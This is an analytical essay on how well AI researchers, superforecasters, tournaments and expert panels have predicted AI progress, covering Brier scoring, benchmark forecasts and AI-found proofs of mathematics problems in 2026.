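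A typical researcher thus considers a very fast takeoff unlikely but not negligible. The answers were surprisingly stable, given that the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years between the last two surveys. Researchers may have had a settled view of what follows human-level AI, or the question may have been so remote from their work that they kept choosing round numbers.

These questions are about progress after machines can already do every task better than people, so they don't cover the jump to general capability that Byrnes predicts. A respondent could expect that jump and still give a low probability to explosive progress after it.

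Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of any one input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. This is mild evidence against the idea that better learning methods are the main driver of AI progress. However, the question was about the past, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood it.

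Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Only 40% chose neural networks, which have since produced nearly all of the most capable systems. A third chose methods that were still completely unknown, so many experts expected some kind of breakthrough.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an independent developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company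 researchers may know more because they see models before release, but they also chose to work where people expect fast progress. Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### What the surveys record well

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". In the FAQ, she gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The first is that politicians deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology are already guessing about its future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. The second is that the answers test claims about what experts believe. For example, people used to say that nobody working in AI feared a catastrophe, and the surveys showed this was false.

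That second use doesn't require accurate forecasts. The 2023 survey would refute a chief executive who claimed that all serious researchers expect full automation within 25 years, or that none do. By Adamczewski's estimate, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree, since 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. The spread also means that most individual forecasts must be poor, because they can't all be close to the truth.

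Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, provided that the wording stays the same. In 2023, respondents gave dates of 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. Whatever causes that gap was also present in 2022, so its effect largely cancels out when the two surveys are compared. Both dates were earlier in 2023 than in 2022. Asking for probabilities at fixed years produces later dates, yet even the respondents asked this way in 2023 put human-level AI 34 years away, compared with a combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

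Researchers' opinions followed events. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but the results of the 2022 survey hardly changed. The large shift came only after ChatGPT had shown the same kind of ability to the general public.

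## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Survey organisers like AI Impacts pay researchers for answering, regardless of accuracy, and their main questions won't resolve for decades. Forecasting tournament organisers set the questions and deadlines in advance, ask for probabilities, and score every entrant with the same formula after each deadline. Unlike a count of hits and misses, these scores reflect how well an entrant's confidence was justified.

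### Scoring a probability

The usual formula for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p has an expected score of

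q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same whatever they state, and (p − q)² is zero only if they state what they believe.

In 2022, superforecasters and subject specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Because the event happened, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.977², or about 0.95, and the specialists' is 0.914², or about 0.84.

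Both scores are terrible, but they don't show which group is more skilled. If AI had missed the gold, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better, with 0.0005 against the specialists' 0.0074. On questions like this, the lower forecast scores 0.119 worse if the event happens and 0.007 better if it doesn't, so it is the better policy if such events happen less than about one time in 18. We can't tell from one gold medal whether they do, but the medal is evidence in favor of the specialists by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7.

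Adding questions helps less if their answers depend on each other. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions tell us as much about average skill as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Questions about AI may well be this closely related, because one new model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading at the same time.

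### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would have achieved by 30 June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The two best known were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

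Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, while resistance to images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly.

The best score on the MATH benchmark in 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. He thought their forecasts were too high, but AI passed 50% in 2022.

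Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast made without that limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

The record score of 50.3% was published on the day the question closed, so the forecasting error would have looked much smaller if the researchers had published a day later. The score came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. The record had risen sevenfold in a year without a new way of learning.

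One reader suggested that forecasters should have checked how fast scores usually rise after a new benchmark appears. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but forecasters could have used this method in 2021, and it would have justified a wider range.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year and did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already have given 74.2%.

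He ranked the Metaculus crowd level with himself, followed by the Persuasion Tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. The order of the specialists and superforecasters is less certain because their questions were about 2024, so he had to judge them against a newer Metaculus forecast instead of actual results.

A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought, based on hallway conversations, that AI researchers were worse than forecasters at predicting progress. But when researchers wrote down probabilities, with a small reward for accuracy, they did better than the superforecasters. He thinks the extra effort explains part of the change, and that researchers who volunteer forecasts may also be better informed than those who don't. Judging a field's foresight by its members' casual remarks, as in the stories about Rutherford and Wright, may therefore underrate it.

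### The Persuasion Tournament

The Persuasion Tournament covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants made forecasts between June and October 2022 and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses those 38. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the progress AI actually made.

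| Measure of AI progress | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad these figures are depends on how closely the four questions are related. Suppose each figure is the probability the group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A well-calibrated group's figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If the four questions were independent, such a group would have an average as low as the superforecasters' in about one tournament in 1,000, and as low as the specialists' in about one in 25. If the questions were perfectly correlated, these chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The actual correlation is somewhere in between, so the superforecasters' record on AI was poor, but it is weaker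 evidence of bad forecasting than four independent misses would be.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

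Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

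Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century, so it did not show whom to trust about the long term, as the organisers had hoped it would. One question that could help is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has, their Brier scores on this question will be 0.98 and 0.83.

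### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast 2025. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey on X or through the site's newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the survey mainly tests the forecasts of people who already expected fast progress. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

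| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
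| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much better than those in Steinhardt's first year, although the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall median.

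Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on each benchmark, but only 58% did for revenue. The average over all seven questions was 77%, close to the intended 80%. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because more than a hundred people gave ranges for the same question, and the seven questions provide only seven outcomes to test them against.

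The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The starting figure was months out of date, and actual revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the right starting point, but it grew almost fivefold.

Other questions depended on how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", which it did. A question about the persuasion rating could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

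### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The monthly surveys began in June 2025, so most forecasts have not resolved yet, but the institute can already track how people revise them.

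The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The experts had seen a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study that later put the figure at 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by estimating a growth multiple, as the AI Digest's readers did for revenue, would have reached 37% starting from 4.1%.

Experts disagreed widely. Their disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Murphy and colleagues found hardly any systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so consulting a different profession would do little to resolve the disagreement.

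The first version of the paper also stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. A panelist who was certain of rapid progress but expected only a fifth of the others to agree should have answered 20%. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

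Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that models complete four times out of five. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

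The same people forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. Even at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take about 17 months, until September 2027. All three groups therefore expected progress to slow, though it had recently been speeding up.

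Experts also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%), which is too low to report as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The implied chance passes 50% in about 2057. The experts gave these answers several months before the mathematical results of late 2026.

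### Mathematics, before and after

Several groups made forecasts about mathematics, and computers can check most of the results. FrontierMath contains problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Apart from the AI Digest's readers, the forecasters were far too low:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest readers, around the start of 2025 | 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
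| Todd, August 2025 | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP public, 2025 | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of its members. His forecast for the end of 2026 was still below the score models reached at the end of 2025.

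Forecasters also made predictions about famous open problems, especially the Millennium Prize Problems. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems, and people had solved only one when the forecasts were made. The next table converts each forecast into a constant yearly chance, a simplification that makes forecasts with different deadlines comparable. The first row comes from the survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the date Todd reports.

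| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| Todd, 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% by 2030 | 4% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |

All these forecasts imply a chance of a few per cent a year, whether they are stated as a date, such as 2054, or as a probability, such as 20% by 2030. The LEAP experts gave only that 20% chance even though their question was the easiest to satisfy, since it counted AI that "substantially" assists in solving a problem as well as AI that solves one.

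On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. This took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

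In October, OpenAI solved half of another prize problem by proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists as a well-defined theory. The other half, the "mass gap", is still open. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer could confirm that the proof was correct, but not that it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The first formal statement was slightly too weak, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work it built on.

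The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, certifies that several independent programs accepted the proof and that its theorem is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis.

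The first of these proofs came within about two years of all the forecasts in the table. An event with a chance of a few per cent a year can happen that soon, so one early success doesn't refute the forecasters. The next two proofs add less evidence than they seem to, because they came from the same generation of models within eleven weeks. A run of errors in the same direction, from MATH in 2022 through the Olympiad in 2025 to the prize problems in 2026, is much harder to attribute to chance.

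Brier scores don't fully capture this kind of error because the score for a yes-or-no question ignores how early the event came. The LEAP experts' 20% forecast for 2030 now scores 0.64, while the same panel's 60% forecast for 2040 scores a respectable 0.16, even though the event happened about 14 years before the 2040 deadline.

At least one person was much too optimistic. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, according to the LessWrong user jessicata, who collects and grades predictions about AI. None did, so he scores 0.36. Todd's 7% for the end of 2027 scores 0.86. McLau's lower score is better, but scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions, and these two questions had different deadlines.

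Byrnes had compared the undiscovered learning algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had found despite a million-dollar prize. AI has now found a proof, which suggests that it may also find other ideas that human researchers have missed. But a computer can check each step of a proof, while research into new ways of learning provides little such feedback along the way.

### Forecasts that held or ran high

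Most forecasters expected AI to have only small effects on growth and employment by now. Todd, who shared that expectation, finds that they were right. The research that Murphy and colleagues cite also shows small effects on total employment, though one study suggests that AI may be reducing entry-level hiring in the most exposed occupations.

This success is weak evidence of skill. Economic output and employment usually change slowly, so a forecast of no change would also have done well. Forecasters could also have been right for opposite reasons. One might have expected AI to improve slowly, and another might have expected rapid improvement that companies would take years to use. Both would have predicted a small effect by 2026, but only the second would have been right about AI.

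AI use and spending rose faster than expected. According to Todd, most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the result was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself expected revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year, which may be too high.

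Individuals who post predictions online have often been too optimistic. Most of the forecasts for 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI. One was that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best actual score was about 37%. Another was that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. As jessicata points out, people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI, so the list doesn't represent forecasters in general.

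The forecast on the list closest to meta-learning is by a user called Testingthewaters. In 2025 they gave roughly a 75% chance that, by 1 February 2026, research on models that keep learning as they read would produce a small model about as good as GPT-4, with weights that update constantly. Shortly before the deadline, they cited several papers as signs of progress but were unsure whether the closest one would work at GPT-4's level. The forecast has a date and a probability but no named test for "at the level of" GPT-4, so people could disagree about whether it came true.

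### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though slightly. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

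Like the early grading of the 2022 survey of researchers, his comparison is biased towards finding underestimates, because he wrote before the forecasts for the end of 2026 had come due. This bias can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath, where the score was nearly three times his forecast with months to go, but it could matter where forecasts were closer to the results.

The rule for executives is also generous, because Todd chose it after seeing the results and it allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as expected to come true. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would outsmart any single person by about the end of 2025. That could happen as late as spring 2029 and still fit the rule.

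Todd gives several reasons for his own errors. He hedged between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and he didn't allow enough for further acceleration. He also treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equally hard, when a rise from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath provides a rough test of the last explanation. A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed, are more sensible to extrapolate. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the best score rose from 2% to about 40%, a 33-fold rise in the odds. Another nine months at that rate would give 90%, close to the actual 94%. But o3 had already been announced by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI measured its score at 18.7%. The same calculation starting from 18.7% gives only 60%. Using odds would have raised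 Todd's forecast well above 32%, but to get near 94% he would also have had to treat o3's jump as part of the trend.

Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. In mathematics there was hardly any gap. Public reports of a 94% score on FrontierMath and of the Navier–Stokes proof both appeared in September 2026, though the proof came from an internal model running thousands of agents. The gap has been wider so far outside mathematics. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, for example, models failed to match a recent human invention.

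Superforecasters may be better at revising their views than their first forecasts suggest. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, while the public's hardly changed. In 2025 the superforecasters generally expected slightly less progress than the experts, but by spring 2026 they expected both AGI and AI that can complete eight-hour tasks to arrive sooner than the experts did.
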